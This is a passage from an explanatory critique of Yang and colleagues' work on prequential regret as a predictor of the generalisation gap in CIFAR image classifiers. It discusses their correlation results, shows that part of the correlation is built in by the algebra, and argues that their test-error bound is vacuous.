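Yang and colleagues tested whether prequential regret predicts how the gap differs between networks. For CIFAR-10 they trained 540 networks, one for each combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, four random seeds and five samples of 15,000 images. They calculated correlations only for networks with a training accuracy above 85%. For CIFAR-100 they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images, varying the depth, weight decay or dropout.

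Their CIFAR-10 experiment copied the design of Kawaguchi and colleagues, so they compared their results with that study's published correlations. The table gives linear (Pearson) correlations with the gap, measured either in loss or in error rate. The bottom two rows add the information in the weights up to a given layer to the information that layer's activations retain about the image beyond its class, and use the layer with the smallest sum.

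| Measure | Loss gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Weights and activations | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Weights and activations, averaged over initial weights | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The bottom row comes from Kawaguchi and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. Using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the networks, the measure in that row has a correlation of 0.86 with the loss gap, and regret has 0.88. Regret leads more clearly on the error gap, with 0.88 compared with 0.76.

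Yang and colleagues attribute the low figures for information in all the weights to the difficulty of estimating mutual information, so we can't conclude from them that mutual information is a poor guide to overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the correlations for regret were again above 0.9, but the other estimates did not finish within 48 hours, so there were no other correlations to compare these with.

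### A correlation that is partly built in

Regret and the loss gap both subtract the final training loss:

regret / n = average loss on first encounter − training loss

loss gap = test loss − training loss

Suppose three networks have the same average loss on first encounter, 1.5 bits, and the same test loss, 0.6 bits, but training losses of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 bits. Their regrets per example are 1.45, 1.3 and 1.1 bits, and their gaps are 0.55, 0.4 and 0.2 bits. Regret and gap are perfectly correlated, but only because both are calculated by subtracting the training loss, the only loss that differs between the networks.

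Regret per example equals the loss gap plus EDL per example, because EDL subtracts the test loss where regret subtracts the training loss. If EDL per example were uncorrelated with the gap and had 0.42 times its standard deviation, the correlation between regret and the gap would still be 0.92. To show that regret adds information about the gap, Yang and colleagues would need to compare it with the training loss alone, which their table omits.

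The problem is probably worse on CIFAR-100, where strong weight decay and dropout made the training loss vary widely. The three underfitted networks with negative regret also had a small gap, and extreme points like these can strengthen a linear correlation.

The correlation with the error gap is also 0.92. It does not follow from the algebra in the same way, though networks with a large loss gap usually have a large error gap too. Regret also partly reflects how well the network predicts new examples, because it predicts each label before training on it. In effect, regret per example is a generalisation gap that uses losses on new examples, measured after training on smaller sets, in place of the final test loss.

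In Bayesian statistics, the marginal likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a whole dataset before seeing any of it. Its negative logarithm is the prequential codelength of an ideal Bayesian learner. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves that the log marginal likelihood exactly equals the sum of the model's average scores on held-out data, taken over every possible number of held-out examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) shows that training speed can estimate the marginal likelihood of linear models, and reports encouraging evidence for deep networks. In both papers, a short codelength, without subtracting any training loss, indicates good predictions.

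Measuring regret requires no separate test set, but it takes more training. Yang and colleagues retrained each network on up to 40 growing portions of its data, which on their schedule takes roughly six times as much training as a single ordinary run. Setting aside a tenth of the data would let researchers measure the gap directly in one run, but would make the training set slightly smaller.

### What the theorem requires

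Yang and colleagues prove that average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, but their definition of this length is unusual. If we keep the training images fixed, draw their labels again from the true probabilities, and retrain with the same random seed, the description length is the average number of bits needed to specify which weights result.

If every image has only one possible label, the weights always come out the same and their description length is zero, however much the network has learned. This length therefore covers only what the weights record about randomness in the labels. The theorem includes what the network learned about the task in a separate term, the extra bits that the prequential code needs because the network does not yet know the true probabilities. The definitions also give an exact equation for the average regret:

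regret = (randomness in the labels − training codelength under the final network) + extra bits while learning

In the earlier example of 1,000 real labels, the best possible loss was 0.1 bits per label and the training loss was close to zero, so the regret of 900 bits consists of 100 bits of memorised randomness and 800 bits of learning. For 1,000 memorised random labels, all 3,320 bits are memorised randomness.

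The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels, taken as one sequence, at least as high a probability as someone who had seen only the images and the weights would. Strong memorising breaks this condition because the weights then reveal the labels, so that person would be certain of them, while the network's own probability is always slightly below one. Underfitting breaks it because the network gives the training labels a very low probability.

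Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold in typical training because, they argue, many sequences of labels lead to the same weights. This is doubtful for weights stored at 32 bits, since changing even one label usually changes every later update slightly. Even if the condition fails, by the equation above, regret can fall short of the theorem's bound by no more than the training codelength. That codelength is small for a network that fits its labels well, but for the three underfitted networks it was so large that the regret became negative.

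### A bound that permits every test error

Yang and colleagues then turn the description length into a limit on test errors. They imagine pooling the training and test examples and splitting them at random. Because their code for the weights depends on which images are in the training set, the full description must also specify the split. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, this takes

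log₂ (number of ways to choose 10,000 examples from 60,000) ≈ 39,000 bits

This makes the bound vacuous. The theorem rules out a given number of test errors only if the probability that a random split would divide the errors so unevenly is below 2^−(description length), times a small constant. In the worst case, a network gets all 50,000 training examples right and all 10,000 test examples wrong. The probability that a random split would put exactly those 10,000 errors in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits, or about 2^−39,000. The description already reaches 39,000 bits before counting the weights, so the theorem cannot rule out even this network.

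The same cancellation happens for any numbers of training and test examples, even if we allow some training errors. A description that specifies the split also identifies the test examples, so "right on the training set, wrong everywhere else" becomes a very short rule.

The version for training with random elements has the same weakness. For a network with no training errors and zero regret, it limits the error rate on the pooled examples to about 42%, but that rate cannot exceed 16.7% anyway, because only 10,000 of the 60,000 examples are test examples. A positive regret loosens the limit further, and the formula multiplies that regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence.

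The regret tracks the gap closely on CIFAR-100, although Yang and colleagues write that the bound does. The case for regret as a sign of overfitting rests on the correlations. The guarantees for language models avoid this problem because their codes do not depend on which examples are in the training set.

### Equal regret, different networks

Regret can track overfitting and still be a poor measure of knowledge. The two networks below have the same regret. All the figures are invented and are in bits per example.

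| Network | Loss on first encounter | Test loss | Training loss | Regret | EDL | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly memorised noisy labels | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Mostly learned the task | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Regret cannot distinguish these networks, because it adds together the information that helps on new examples and the information that does not. It can rank networks by overfitting when they all absorb similar amounts of generalisable information from the same task, so that differences in regret come mostly from memorising. The networks in each of Yang and colleagues' experiments come close to this, since they shared a task and a training-set size. A higher regret on a hard dataset than on an easy one may only mean that there was more to learn.
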